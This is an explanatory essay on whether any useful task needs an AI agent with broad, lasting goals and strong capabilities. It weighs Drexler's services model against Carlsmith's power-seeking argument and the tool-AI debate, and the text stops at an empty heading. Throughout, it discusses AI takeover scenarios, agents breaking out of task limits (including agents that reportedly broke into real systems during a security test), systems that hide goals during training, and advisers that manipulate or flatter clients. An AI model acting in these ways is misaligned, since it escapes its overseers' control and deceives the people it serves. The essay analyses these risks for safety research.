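# Does any useful task require an AI agent with both broad goals and strong capabilities?

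## What the claim says and what would refute it

An AI agent is a system that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal. These goals vary widely in how much of the world they concern and how long they last. A program that plays one game of Go has a goal that ends with the game, whereas a system meant to keep making a company richer has a goal with no end point. Much of the writing on catastrophic risk from AI concerns agents with broad, lasting goals and abilities strong enough to prevail against human opposition. People disagree about whether there is a practical need to build such agents.

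The best-known argument that no useful task requires an AI agent with both broad goals and strong capabilities comes from Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a technical report for the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford. Drexler proposes that general AI ability could come from a large collection of task-focused systems, which he calls services, including one that builds new services on request. He calls this scheme Comprehensive AI Services, or CAIS (the "services model" from here on). Section 12 of the report is titled "AGI agents offer no compelling value". The artificial general intelligence (AGI) agents he has in mind could improve themselves to a superhuman level, gaining knowledge and power along the way.

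Drexler responds to two arguments that such agents are nearly unavoidable. The first is that AI which improves AI will turn into an AGI agent more or less by itself. He replies that AI research consists of many separate tasks, such as devising a training algorithm or designing a chip, and that developers can automate these piece by piece. The improvement then happens in the research process, and no single system has to rewrite itself. The second argument is that AGI agents would be uniquely valuable. Drexler replies that people value AI for what it does, such as driving a car, designing a spacecraft or caring for a patient. No single service needs every competence at once, and meeting the demand for new services requires only a general ability to develop them. He grants that scientific curiosity may well lead someone to build an agent with open-ended, self-directed abilities, but argues that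 military competition, economic competition and the wish to improve human welfare do not in themselves require one. In November 2025, he made a related point in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (Drexler, 2025), tracing deep intuitions about intelligence to the fact that every intelligence people had known arose through biological evolution.

The claim matters because the classic takeover scenario depends partly on people having incentives to build such agents. In that scenario, a very capable agent has goals its makers did not intend, and control over money, computers and people would help it reach them. Its makers then find that they can no longer stop it. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith (2021) broke the argument into six premises, the second of which is that people will have strong incentives to build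 and deploy such systems. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe by this route before 2070 at about 5%, and raised it to more than 10% a year later. He gives their usefulness the most weight among his reasons for expecting such systems, and writes that he would be substantially comforted to learn that they are not uniquely useful for the tasks people want done.

If Drexler is right, the takeover scenario requires an agent that nobody has a good practical reason to build. It could still happen, and Drexler himself thinks somebody will probably build AGI unless others actively prevent it, because so many people want to see it built. He adds that advanced AI services would make it easier to build. But governments could ban such an agent with little loss if safer products did the same work. A ban would be much harder if the agent were the only means of curing a disease or keeping a firm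 in business.

### The dangerous combination

Carlsmith's argument concerns systems that meet three conditions. The first is *advanced capability*, which means that the system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that confer real power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, or business and military strategy. This requires less than AGI, and many smaller systems working together can meet the condition. The second is *agentic planning*, which means that the system uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. AlphaGo, the program that plays Go, plans in this sense, but a thermostat does not. A system that writes an excellent business plan on request qualifies only if it produces the plan to promote some objective of its own.

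The third condition, *strategic awareness*, requires the system's model of the world to be broad and accurate enough to represent what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people and the real environment. As a rough test, Carlsmith asks whether the system could say, about as well as a person, what would happen if it had more computing power or if it tried to stop people from turning it off. The system must also use that knowledge when it plans. AlphaGo doesn't meet this condition because it models only the game of Go.

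These conditions put almost no limits on the goals themselves. Carlsmith explicitly does not assume simple, long-term or constant objectives, and a system that plans only to take a single action still counts. But the goals matter most for Drexler's claim, so the definition needs two more parts. *Breadth* is how much of the world a goal covers, and *duration* is how long the goal keeps giving the system something to do. The two can vary independently. For example, a system that must keep one bridge standing for ever has a narrow goal of unlimited duration. Winning a national election this Thursday is a broad goal, but it ends that day. *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (Carlsmith, 2025) later made duration explicit by listing motivations that extend over long time horizons as a prerequisite for serious concern.

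A system has the *dangerous combination* if it has broad, lasting goals about the world and can plan, act and overcome resistance in pursuit of them.

A goal with a narrow subject can still be unlimited. Drexler recalls Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, telling him around 1990 that playing the best possible game of chess is a narrow aim, yet turning every accessible resource into chess-playing machinery would serve it. A *bounded* task therefore has a set end, a limited scope, and a limited budget of time and resources. Rohin Shah's (2019) summary of Drexler's report, *Reframing Superintelligence*, defines a service as something that delivers bounded results for some task using bounded resources in bounded time. A chess program with a fixed computer and two hours on the clock meets that definition, but Minsky's chess player does not, because it has no limit on the resources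 it may use.

### Instrumental subgoals

The reason for singling out this combination is the idea of an *instrumental subgoal*, something that is useful for almost any goal, such as money. Carlsmith observes that most people don't devote themselves to founding a billion-dollar company, because the likely return on the effort is too low. Most would still cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque, whether they wanted to endow a hospital or be left in peace on an island. For an AI agent, the usual list of instrumental subgoals, which Carlsmith and Drexler both take from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is staying in operation, keeping its present goals from being altered, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and acquiring resources. Instrumental convergence is the hypothesis that capable agents with very different goals will tend to pursue these same subgoals.

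Extra resources are attractive only to a system that has a use for them and can get them easily. A highly capable system without a broad goal has no such use. In his *Book Review* of Drexler's report, Scott Alexander (2019) imagines a future Google Translate that surpasses every human translator and copes with puns across several languages, and remarks that it would still be just a translation app. Drexler explains that when a system's goal is to translate the sentence in front of it, securing extra computers for next year wastes effort. Developers who optimise the system for translation will therefore tend to remove such planning if it ever appears.

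An AI system with a broad goal but weak capabilities lacks the means to take over the world. Carlsmith (2024), in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, assumes that attempting a takeover is rational for an AI system only if the system sees a realistic chance of success. Carlsmith notes that classic analyses rely heavily on the assumption that the systems in question could take over very easily and in many different ways. A weak system with a broad goal has more to gain from doing what people ask. It might stop doing so as its abilities grew, so its goals still matter to anyone who plans to make it stronger.

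A time limit restricts instrumental subgoals but doesn't eliminate them. Shah says a service will have none of the usual subgoals unless they help with the task before the limit arrives. For example, OpenAI trained two teams of AI players to play hide and seek in a simulated space with movable blocks and ramps. It rewarded the hiders for staying out of sight and the seekers for spotting them, but rewarded neither team for touching the objects. The hiders still learned to barricade themselves in with blocks, the seekers learned to get in by using a ramp, and the hiders then learned to take the ramp first and lock it away. Carlsmith cites this as a rudimentary case of resource acquisition, but notes that the trainers were not trying to discourage it. The players had a very narrow goal, and they acquired resources only within the game. The protection a limit offers thus depends on how much the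 system can do before it arrives. Carlsmith similarly argues that short-term objectives in general weaken the incentive to gather power but still leave an extremely capable system time to do a lot of harm.

The claim also needs qualifying because instrumental convergence is an empirical hypothesis, and Carlsmith presents it as one. He describes a system that runs an electricity grid and, because of a fault in its objectives, plans carefully to supply only one of two towns. The system does harm but might never consider gaining control of anything else. He also says this is one of the parts of the argument where his abstractions are most likely to mislead. The classic account therefore gives reason to fear a system with the dangerous combination, but it could be wrong about how such a system would behave.

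### Three claims under one heading

The statement that nobody needs the dangerous combination can mean at least three things:

- The *possibility claim*: for every useful task, some system without the dangerous combination could do it.
- The *cost claim*: such a system could do the task about as well, as fast and as cheaply as an agent with the combination.
- The *training claim*: the methods developers use will yield such systems, and will not produce the combination as a by-product.

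Carlsmith's three reasons for expecting systems that plan and are strategically aware are similar to these. Such systems are useful; training one may be the most efficient way to automate a task, even where other designs would work; and the relevant properties may appear unintended in any sufficiently sophisticated system. He uses furniture to illustrate how what buyers want can differ from what makers produce. If flammable wood is the only material for tables, or the cheapest, people have an incentive to make flammable tables, even though customers would pay just as much for fire-resistant ones. Drexler's observation that people value AI for its services describes what customers want, but leaves open what developers are able to build.

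The possibility claim would be refuted by a single useful task that no system could do without both broad goals and strong capabilities. Building a service that does a task without the combination shows that the claim holds for that task, but failing to build one proves little, since someone may succeed later. A counterexample would therefore need an argument that the task, by its nature, consists of pursuing a broad and lasting goal. Evidence about how people do the task is weak support for such an argument. Carlsmith thinks planning agents are very useful, but he judges the record of inferences of the form "humans do this task using that ability, so AI will need it too" to be quite poor.

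Evidence on the cost claim has to come from comparing services with a single general agent, and the gap between them has to last, because both sides predict an early lead for services. Shah expects services to arrive first because structured approaches tend to be available sooner and to need less computing power. But he expects the single agent to outperform services at most tasks once someone can build it. He bases this second prediction on the record of end-to-end training, in which developers train one system on the whole task, from raw input to final output, instead of assembling separately built parts. He says this approach won in computer vision and language processing and was winning in robotics.

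That record favours unified systems, which need not have broad and lasting goals. Developers can train a translation system end to end, and it will still have nothing left to do once it has translated the sentence. A performance gap would count against the cost claim only if it came from the breadth or duration of an agent's goals, with general competence held roughly equal. Comparisons that separate these factors are hard to make, and Shah's examples do not separate them.

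The training claim can be tested more directly than the others by observing existing systems. Training selects for behaviour, and the same behaviour can come from more than one goal. Carlsmith borrows an example in which developers train a system to reach the exit of a maze, and every exit in the training data has a green arrow beside it. The system may learn to look for green arrows instead of exits, which developers would discover if they put the arrow somewhere else in a later maze. For the training claim, the corresponding discovery would be a system that was trained and deployed for bounded tasks but pursued something beyond their limits.

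Bad behaviour of that sort is stronger evidence than good behaviour. A strategically aware system with quite different aims might perform well in training in order to be deployed, so a clean record is consistent with the training claim being either true or false. A clean record is still some evidence, and it is stronger when testers have searched hard for inputs that would expose a hidden goal.

If the cost claim is true, so is the possibility claim, but both could be true while the training claim is false. Safe designs would then exist, but developers would not reliably get them. Drexler comes nearest to the cost claim in section 12, where he writes that there is "no compelling, practical motivation" for AGI agents, but he is discussing agents that modify themselves. Carlsmith remarks in a footnote that many of Drexler's arguments concern self-improving or "unbounded" agents, which are not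 the ones whose usefulness Carlsmith is discussing. An agent could pursue a broad goal for years without modifying its own code, so a proof that self-modification is useless would not show that such an agent is useless.

Drexler also varies in how far he takes the point. In one place he writes that essentially all practical tasks are, or can be, bounded in scope and duration. In another he argues that translation is safe however much the translator knows, expects a wide range of tasks to follow the same pattern, and calls the extent of that range an open question.

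### The risk of circularity

The services model can be read so that no task could count against it. In section 13.3 of his report, Drexler explains that the "comprehensive" in Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS) is effectively equivalent to the "general" in artificial general intelligence. He concludes that to propose that an AGI agent could provide some service beyond the model is "either to misunderstand the CAIS model, or to reject it". In the same passage, he counts dangerous services among those the model covers, including building AGI agents whose goals conflict with human ones.

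Suppose a critic finds a task that only an agent with broad and lasting goals can perform. A defender can answer that the model includes a service for building such agents, which could then perform the task, so the task still lies within the model. This answer is valid, but it has no bearing on whether people need dangerous agents. The same ambiguity came up in the discussion under Shah's summary. The computer scientist Wei Dai asked why nobody would assemble an AGI out of services, or hire services to design one, as soon as they could. Shah gave what he took to be Drexler's reply, that services could do any task an AGI could do, but added that he disagreed because unified agents seemed to work better. The reply cannot be false if it is a definition, but Shah was disputing it as a forecast about performance, which can be false.

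In this passage, Drexler uses the inclusive definition only to argue that a collection of services need not be less general than a single agent, and it is harmless for that purpose. He also allows that a critic may reject the model as infeasible or incoherent. The definition becomes a problem only when someone uses it to argue that dangerous agents are unnecessary.

The claim needs a few stipulations to be falsifiable. The first is that building a dangerous agent to do the work counts as a failure. Neither the components that perform the task nor the system they form may combine broad goals with strong capabilities. The rule covers the whole system because Drexler himself warns that coupled services could develop risky, agent-like behaviour that nobody intended, and because Carlsmith's definition allows a planning agent to consist entirely of parts that do not plan.

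The tasks also need a description that is independent of the systems. "Find a treatment for this disease" names a result, whereas "act as an autonomous scientist" names a kind of worker and so assumes an answer to the question. Drexler comes close to such a test when he writes that it is difficult to identify bounded human goals that other means could serve more readily. A critic could refute this comparative claim with an example. But he sets aside goals that are explicitly "world-optimizing", and a defender might push any awkward case into that category. Listing useful tasks from what people and organisations actually want done, before asking which tasks have natural limits, would guard against this. Some of what they want may be open-ended, as a company's aims can be. Drexler acknowledges this when he includes money-maximisers among the agents that people might deliberately build, and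 he says that they present particularly difficult problems.

The definition of "useful" should exclude seizing power. Wei Dai pointed out that the chance to take over the world before others can prepare a defence might be enough to motivate many people to build an AGI quickly. This is a serious reason to expect dangerous agents, but if seizing power counted as a useful task, the claim would fail for a reason that has little to do with medicine, engineering or commerce.

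Finally, the two systems being compared must use the same generation of technology, and the price of the service must include any human supervision it needs. The claim is then that, for each result on the list, developers using their normal methods can obtain a system that delivers it at similar cost and quality, without the dangerous combination of broad goals and strong capabilities in any part or in the whole. A single task for which this is false would refute the claim. The refutation could also be partial, since Drexler concedes that no bright line separates safe services from unsafe agents. For example, a task might require a goal that lasts for months but covers only one laboratory.

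## Translation: wide knowledge put to a narrow task

The German word *Schloss* can mean a castle or a lock, and a translator has to work out from the rest of the text which one the author meant. Harder texts require more knowledge. Drexler lists psychology, philosophy, history, geophysics, chemistry and engineering among the subjects that could improve a translation system, and he expects developers to have strong incentives to add more. Yet each job is still small, because the system only has to take in one text and produce another. In a talk in London in 2018, Drexler offered this as a model case of superintelligence without agency. Even a system that knew everything about the world and about people would still be a mathematical function that turns one string of characters into another.

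Extra knowledge changes which translation the system produces, but the translation is still judged against the original text. Later events can't make "castle" a more accurate rendering of the word. A superhuman translator might need to know how coups succeed to translate a history of one. It could then pass Carlsmith's rough test for strategic awareness, but it would not meet his full condition, because it doesn't use that knowledge to make plans.

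The same knowledge becomes dangerous when developers judge a system by its wider effects on the world. Drexler warns that autonomous corporations could create enormous risks if they used similar understanding to pursue profit without constraints. He also mentions XiaoIce, a chatbot whose training objectives include making conversations as long as possible. If a company trained a translation system to bring customers back, rather than to translate accurately, training would favour whatever made them return, including flattery. The system's safety therefore depends on how developers score its translations.

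Drexler's evidence comes from Google's translation systems of 2016 and 2017. Google's researchers trained one network on 12 language pairs, using no more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) than a system for a single pair, and it came reasonably close to the best single-pair systems. Sentences with the same meaning produced similar internal patterns whatever their language, which suggests that the network represented meaning partly independently of language. A later design, with 137 billion parameters, sent each fragment of text to a few of its thousands of small "expert" networks, which came to specialise without anyone assigning them subjects. These systems became more knowledgeable while their task stayed the same. But they were too weak to scheme, so Drexler has to rely on the argument about the standard of success for a superhuman translator.

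### How services are meant to cover every task

The services model extends this pattern from one task to all tasks. Someone first specifies a task, which they can do without a formal definition. People who build a translation system specify the task through example translations, a scoring rule and limits on computing, without writing down what it means to translate. For new requests, Drexler imagines services that interpret what a customer wants, suggest ways to build it and ask for clarification.

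Developers, or AI systems doing their work, then choose components and training methods, train a system on examples of the task, measure the results and revise. They release a fixed version, collect experience from all the copies in use, and train and test the next version centrally. Makers of self-driving cars, for example, can learn from millions of miles of driving a day.

Larger tasks need several services, and some mechanism has to select them. Drexler pictures a space of tasks in which similar tasks lie close together. Each service covers part of this space, and a more general service covers a larger part. A computer can represent each task and service as a list of numbers, then look for the services whose numbers are closest to the task's. Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, already used this method to recommend products, with billions of items and customers. The search algorithm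 could return 100 close matches from more than ten million entries within milliseconds.

When existing services don't cover a task, it will go to services that build new ones. The quickest of these use metalearning, in which a system learns how to learn new tasks of a general kind. The first customer for a new task has to wait while the system gathers data and trains. If metalearning fails, broader and more expensive research services look for new network designs, training algorithms and data. The resulting service is available to the next customer at once. Services that build services can also build and improve one another, so Drexler calls the apparent regress "loopy, not infinite". Building a translation system is a bounded task, because it can have a deadline and a budget.

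"Every task" therefore means every task for which the collection has a service or can assemble or build one. This assumes that AI research divides into services, which is disputed, and that hard tasks break down into parts that developers can train for. Commenting on Shah's summary of Drexler, Wei Dai asked how anyone would build a service to predict how disruptive a new technology will be. Few historical examples exist to train on, and they might not apply to new social conditions. A general-purpose reasoner might be able to make such predictions, but it could also replace many of the narrow services.

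Shah had no detailed design. He compared the services model to iterated amplification, a scheme in which a system splits a hard question into smaller ones until it can answer each directly. If a question couldn't be split this way, only a general reasoner could answer it. That would be a serious problem for the model of many narrow services, but a less serious one for the claim that nobody needs the dangerous combination of broad goals and strong capabilities, since a general reasoner can answer a question and stop.

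### The bounded-task argument

A secret plan to gain power earns no reward in a bounded task, so training that penalises computation tends to remove such planning. Drexler compares this with vehicle design, where a racing car cannot carry a load of passengers and a bus cannot set a land speed record. He argues that stronger optimisation for a bounded task narrows what the system does, whereas many writers on AI risk treat stronger optimisation as a source of danger.

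He makes this conditional on a bounded objective and on scoring that penalizes resource use and unintended effects that people care about. Developers can set the penalty for computing above its market price to discourage planning unrelated to the task.

Donald Hobson, another commenter under Shah's summary, doubted that any of this would contain a capable system, because the barriers around it have many gaps. Shah replied that a system would need practice to break out. Its first attempts would fail and contribute nothing to the task, so training would discourage them long before the system became good at breaking out. Hobson answered that an intelligent enough planner would succeed the first time, as a perfect reasoner would at chess once it had the rules. Shah agreed in principle but said that nobody had any idea how to build such a planner.

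Shah's reply fitted the game-playing systems of 2019, which learned mostly by trial and error, but it is weaker for language models. In 2023, Drexler himself observed that these models acquire wide knowledge and skills with little or no learning through action. A model that has read many accounts of computer break-ins already knows something about how they are done, so it may never make a clumsy first attempt that training could discourage.

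Shah makes an exception to the argument for subgoals that help before the limit arrives. This exception hardly matters when a system translates a single sentence, because the system has only a moment to work and can affect only the text it returns. But a system with a whole book to translate, a week, internet access and a spending account could do better work by renting more computers, or by breaking into a publisher's server and copying an unpublished translation. Both would help before the deadline. The exception matters more when the system has more time, a harder task or greater reach. In 2026, agents taking a security test broke into real systems while working on a limited task.

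### Systems that learn or plan while they run

Much of the argument assumes that the system no longer changes once it is in use. Drexler points out that learning and competence are separate. If a drug stopped a brilliant engineer from forming new long-term memories, we would still recognise her intelligence. Software developers routinely separate learning from competence. In reinforcement learning, a training algorithm strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. Developers can then switch the algorithm off and run a fixed copy, which receives no rewards.

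Shah objected that this misses the systems people worry about, which learn or plan while they run. Training can produce a system that learns new behaviour in use even though its parameters stay the same. Developers can also leave the training algorithm running after release. A fixed network with external memory can carry out a planning process separate from the training procedure.

External memory weakens the limits on a task more than anything else does. Suppose a translation system keeps notes on a long novel so that it translates a nickname the same way in chapter 20 as in chapter 1. The network is fixed and each chapter is a separate job, but notes from one job can change how the system does later ones, so twenty short tasks start to resemble one long one.

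Planning during use is less worrying when few actions are available. As one commenter noted under Shah's summary, Google Maps searches for a new route on every trip and can plan around obstacles, but only using the roads on its map. A translator that planned a paragraph's structure before writing it would be similarly confined, and the danger comes when the plan can include actions outside the text.

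Drexler's partial answer is that memory is a distinct part of a computer, and that developers can control what a system retains and restore it to its original state after every job. This is enough to preserve the possibility claim for translation. But erasing useful notes may reduce quality, so Shah's objection bears more on the cost claim. Quality doesn't suffer when the job is a single sentence. For a novel, a list of names and terms that a human editor can read would probably recover much of the lost quality.

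Shah also worried about inner optimisers, which are search processes that arise inside a network during training and may aim at something other than what the developers intended. Resetting the memory would make such an aim harder to pursue over time, but would not prevent training from producing it. Good translations cannot settle this doubt about the training claim.

### General models and Drexler's reply

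Drexler expected efficiency to keep systems narrow. He wrote in 2019 that an efficient translation system will never plan a path for a vehicle, and that skills so far from its task would be "reliably absent". He called generality "a challenge, not a default". In the 2018 talk, he doubted that training one system on everything was even a coherent idea. The system would have to become competent in organic chemistry, ancient Greek and controlling tennis-playing robots, and he could not see what reward would make these a single task.

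Developers train language models to predict the next piece of a text, and this one task teaches a model something about many of the subjects people write about, including some chemistry and some Greek. OpenAI published its paper on the language model GPT-2 a month after Drexler's report. As of 2026, a single general model can translate a letter, write a program and, given tools and an instruction, carry out a series of actions as an agent.

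The pressure towards efficiency did not prevent this, because developers stopped optimising for one task at a time. Planning a route is irrelevant to translating a letter, but a company that sells the same model to customers with thousands of different jobs has a use for nearly every skill, and it can spread the cost of training over all those customers.

After exchanging emails with Drexler, Shah had separated two questions. The first was whether AI systems would consist of distinct, transparent parts or would be opaque and well integrated. He expected integrated systems gradually to replace modular ones, and the success of general models supports him. The second was whether integrated systems would have the long-term goals of the classic takeover scenario. He thought it reasonable to predict that systems would specialise in bounded tasks and would not search broadly for long-term plans.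 They turned out much less specialised than he predicted, but a model can have many skills without having a plan of its own.

In 2023, Drexler reassessed his report in light of language models. He wrote that he had pictured specialised systems providing specialised services, and that the technology had moved far from anything he had anticipated. He still thought his abstract model fitted the facts quite well. Developers use further training and instructions to adapt one general model to many distinct services, so in his view generality makes specialisation easier.

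He also accepted that language models had significantly, though not decisively, weakened his report's argument that putting every ability into one agent would add complexity for little reward. He thought general agents might be easier to build than he had believed, but he still knew of no persuasive argument that a powerful unitary agent would be more valuable than an organised set of task-focused ones.

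The 2019 report gave two reasons to trust a superhuman translator. It would lack dangerous skills, and it would lack any goal that required them. The first reason no longer applies when the translator is a general model, which may also be able to write an attack on a computer network. The second has held up better. General models know far more than Google's 2016 networks did, but when given a sentence to translate, they ordinarily translate it and stop. This supports Drexler's central point that wide knowledge does not bring wide goals.

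A model's lack of a goal is now a weaker safeguard than it was, because a user can supply one. In 2023, Drexler noted that language models show intelligence without goals, yet depending on the prompt, they can readily act like a system that pursues bounded goals or one that proposes plans for world conquest. He called the implications far from reassuring. Google's 2016 translator would have had to be replaced with a different system to work as an agent, but a general model may need only tools and a new instruction.

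For translation, the possibility claim is true and the cost claim seems sound. A general model's advantage over a specialised one comes from its shared knowledge and skill, and a lasting goal would not improve its translations. The training claim is weaker, because a developer who starts from a general model to build a good translator also gets abilities the task does not need. One remedy is distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one on a single task. Drexler listed it in 2019 as a way to limit how much information a system contains, and by 2023 he could cite research in which much smaller, task-specific models outperformed large language models.

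## Engineering design and planning advice

People judge a bridge or a city's flood defences by how they perform once built, whereas they can check a translation against the original text. A system that produces good plans therefore has to predict how actions will change the world, and its developers have to score it on those predictions. This scoring is closer to the kind that would make a knowledgeable translation system dangerous. The obvious safeguard is to let the system propose plans and leave the decision to people.

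Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for this safeguard in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, a group concerned with the risks of advanced AI that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The relevant part, reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, uses Google Maps as its first example. The program considers several routes, scores each on distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can ignore it or change the settings.

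Karnofsky called a system of this kind *tool AI*. A tool and an agent both use the available data to calculate which action would maximise a chosen quantity. The tool then displays that action with its likely effects and the leading alternatives, while the agent carries it out. Programmers can choose between the two whenever the calculation is a separate step in the code, which Karnofsky thought was true of nearly all modern software. A tool might misread a question and rank the wrong option first. But its instructions are to calculate and display, not to maximise anything in the world, so he saw no reason to expect it to deceive users deliberately.

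One objection was that a planner needs data, and gathering data is an action. Karnofsky replied that a tool can treat its existing data as fixed and explain what further data it recommends collecting, and why. Others argued that people would build agents anyway to gain power over their rivals. He answered that such people would also ignore any theory of safe agents, so the remedy was security measures to stop them.

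### The search behind the plan

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, replied the same year that a tool and an agent would look much more alike inside than outside. Both must work out what the user wants, model the consequences of actions and search for a good option. Karnofsky had sketched the search as a loop through every possible action, but no computer can check every action in the real world. Yudkowsky gave the example of researchers who took 15 years to prove that some Rubik's Cube positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to write a program that solves any position in 20 or fewer. They had to study the puzzle's structure and invent new software. A planner that did better than people at such problems would also need to do original research and write its own code.

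The display step worried him as well. A full explanation of why the chess computer Deep Blue recommended a pawn move would be a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a planner proposed a DNA sequence for a protein that was supposed to cure cancer, people could not confirm for themselves even that the protein would fold as described. (Software such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold can now test the folding, but not whether the protein would cure cancer.) Developers might respond by rewarding plans that people find understandable. The score would then depend on what people believe, and the system could raise it by changing their beliefs.

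Yudkowsky later made the point more strongly in a late-2021 email included in *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022). He wrote that AI systems able to do better safety research than people would be dangerous because of the power of the work itself. A dialogue in *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* applies the same idea to a system that only writes plans. One speaker says that the problem lies in the difficulty of searching for a plan, and that people wrongly attribute it to the AI that decides and acts.

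This seems right for some plans and wrong for others. Chess programs search far better than any person, and their developers could easily specify a good result safely because the programs search only legal moves. Software that designs an aircraft bracket searches over shapes and materials, so however good the search becomes, it won't produce a plan to deceive an inspector. The danger depends on both how hard the problem is and the range of actions a plan may include.

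Karnofsky himself became less confident in the tool approach. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he recalled guessing that experts might be unconcerned about AI risk because of the difference between tools and agents. He gave his technical reasons in a longer companion document, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*. Reinforcement learning might make an effective agent much easier and faster to build than an effective tool, and deep learning made it very hard to see how a system reached its conclusions. He still saw potential in tools but thought the approach was more likely to prove infeasible.

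Karnofsky expected that people would be able to read an AI tool's calculations and that acting on its results would be a separate step. Language models have since turned out to have only the second feature. Nobody can read the reasons for a model's plan from its parameters as a programmer can read the scores in a route planner. But the plan still isn't carried out unless someone follows it or connects the model to other software.

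### Splitting up the design work

Drexler accepts more of Yudkowsky's premise than Karnofsky did. He expects great demand for design systems that can model the world, make plans and talk with people, the features that classic accounts of AI risk treat as hazardous. He would address this risk by dividing the work among components.

A customer describes what they want in words and sketches, which a conversational component turns into a rough concept. Another component turns the concept into technical specifications, which the customer helps refine. In the central loop, the system proposes designs, simulates them, and scores them against the objectives and constraints, including constraints nobody stated because they seemed obvious. Other systems screen the finished designs and compare them with competing ones before anyone builds them.

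For a footbridge, one component might propose a lighter deck, a simulator might show that it sways in the wind, and a critic might point out that maintenance crews couldn't reach the bolts. The city's engineer would then choose among the remaining designs. Developers score the proposer on how its designs perform in simulation, so bribing an inspector wouldn't raise its score. Drexler points out that human engineers divide design work in much the same way. A single agent would have to perform the same tasks, but people couldn't see it doing them.

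The possibility claim looks sound for this kind of design work, because a system can be extremely good at designing bridges without having any goal that lasts beyond the order. The cost claim is also plausible. Drexler is right that finding out what people want is part of designing something for them, and a few weeks of human review add little to a project that takes years to build.

Even with this division, the central loop is still the search that worried Yudkowsky. But the division lets people inspect the process at several points, and something other than the proposer judges the proposals. The separate judgment helps less when a developer builds the proposer, simulator and critic from one general model, because all three may overlook the same fault. Drexler argues that deceptive collusion among such systems would require peculiar and fragile conditions, but they could overlook the same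 fault without colluding.

### Scoring advice without rewarding persuasion

If developers score an AI adviser on the actual results of its advice, they also reward it for getting the advice accepted, because a rejected plan achieves nothing. Drexler expects such an adviser to distort its estimates of costs, benefits and risks so that fallible clients choose what it has calculated to be best. He proposes instead scoring advice on the results it would produce if the client followed it.

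Suppose a client follows advice with probability *p*, and the outcome is worth *V* if they follow it and nothing if they don't. Scoring on actual results gives an expected score of *p* × *V*, while Drexler's rule gives *V*. For example, suppose an adviser recommends new heating worth 10 points to a household. A frank description persuades half of all households, and a misleading one persuades 90%. Scored on results, the frank description averages 5 points and the misleading one 9. Under Drexler's rule both score 10, so misleading households doesn't raise the system's score.

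Drexler's rule also deals with a case that Yudkowsky used against tool AI. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the system reports that death is certain and near. The patient despairs and commits suicide, which ends the disease at no cost and would count as a success for a system scored on results. Drexler's rule scores only the effect of following a recommended treatment, so the effect of reading the message earns no credit.

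The rule can be difficult to apply. A developer who trains an adviser on real outcomes sees results only from clients who took the advice, and these clients may differ from the rest. If only healthy patients agree to a risky operation, the operation will look safer than it is. A commenter under the repost of Karnofsky's objection pointed out a related difficulty with tool AI, which is that predicting what happens if people carry out an action is different from predicting what happens if the program recommends it. How an adviser presents its advice can also affect results after clients accept it. A frightened household may maintain its heating more carefully, so even a system scored only on followed advice could score slightly higher by frightening people.

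Drexler expects that many developers won't use the rule. If they measure success by demand for their systems' advice, they will favor the most appealing advice, and he compares the result to news stories that attract attention by being false. Developers train language models partly on people's ratings of the models' answers, which can reward an answer for pleasing the rater. The possibility claim therefore holds for neutral advice, but the training claim is doubtful.

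### A harmless planner and a harmful plan

As Drexler says, removing the incentive to persuade does not make the plan itself safe. Avoiding options that meet the request in a perverse way depends on how good the options are and how well they are assessed.

In the comments under Shah's summary of Drexler, Wei Dai illustrated why this matters. He imagined asking a bounded plan maker for a plan to cure cancer. To build a powerful system quickly, someone has removed the part that makes plans suitable for human readers and optimised the planner to write plans for machines to carry out. Wei Dai asked why being a bounded service would stop the planner from producing a plan that eliminates human cancer by causing human extinction. The plan could also include deceiving anyone who might interfere.

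The planner in this example has no goals of its own. It writes the plan within its budget and stops, and the dangerous subgoals appear only as steps in the document. If a machine then follows those steps, the outcome is as bad as if an agent had devised them for itself.

Shah admitted he had been wrong to suggest that a bounded planner avoids these subgoals. He replied that the subgoals are now "one level up", in the plan instead of the planner. He said this seemed like a different and easier problem, though he couldn't really explain why. One possible reason he gave was that developers could ask for a plan that cures cancer in the sense people ordinarily mean. Another was that a written plan is easier to examine than the inside of a network. Wei Dai said he only vaguely understood the argument. Shah agreed that the point was an important crux and that the arguments weren't strong enough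 to convince everyone.

His second reason has some force, because a reader would notice a step that involved kidnapping a regulator. It is weaker when the plan has thousands of steps, or when the harm comes from a step that looks ordinary, such as releasing a modified virus that attacks tumours. Plans for long projects also have to cover what to do when something goes wrong. A plan that specifies a response to every setback, including human opposition, is already close to being an agent's program, and anyone who approves it approves all those responses at once.

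Wei Dai then asked why someone couldn't connect a plan maker to a plan executor and connect both to the internet. Shah thought Drexler wouldn't call the result an AGI agent, because nobody would have trained the whole system towards one long-term goal. People could still read the plan before the system executed it, or check it with a model of human approval. But if the goal is broad and lasting, the combined system has the dangerous combination of broad goals and strong capabilities. Having a person decide whether to execute each plan avoids this, though companies will have commercial reasons to remove that step.

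Another commenter, Peter McCluskey, suspected that "cure cancer" was too broad a request for Drexler to consider safe, and that people were meant to break it into narrower tasks. After rereading the report, he concluded that Drexler would let senior decision makers use planners capable of dangerously broad plans, and that these decision makers would probably restrict access to the planners. This assumes that fairly responsible organisations get such systems well before anyone else. McCluskey found that plausible but called it one of the weakest parts of Drexler's analysis. General language models have weakened the assumption further, since anyone with access to one can ask for a plan of any breadth.

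### Plans that turn the tool into an agent

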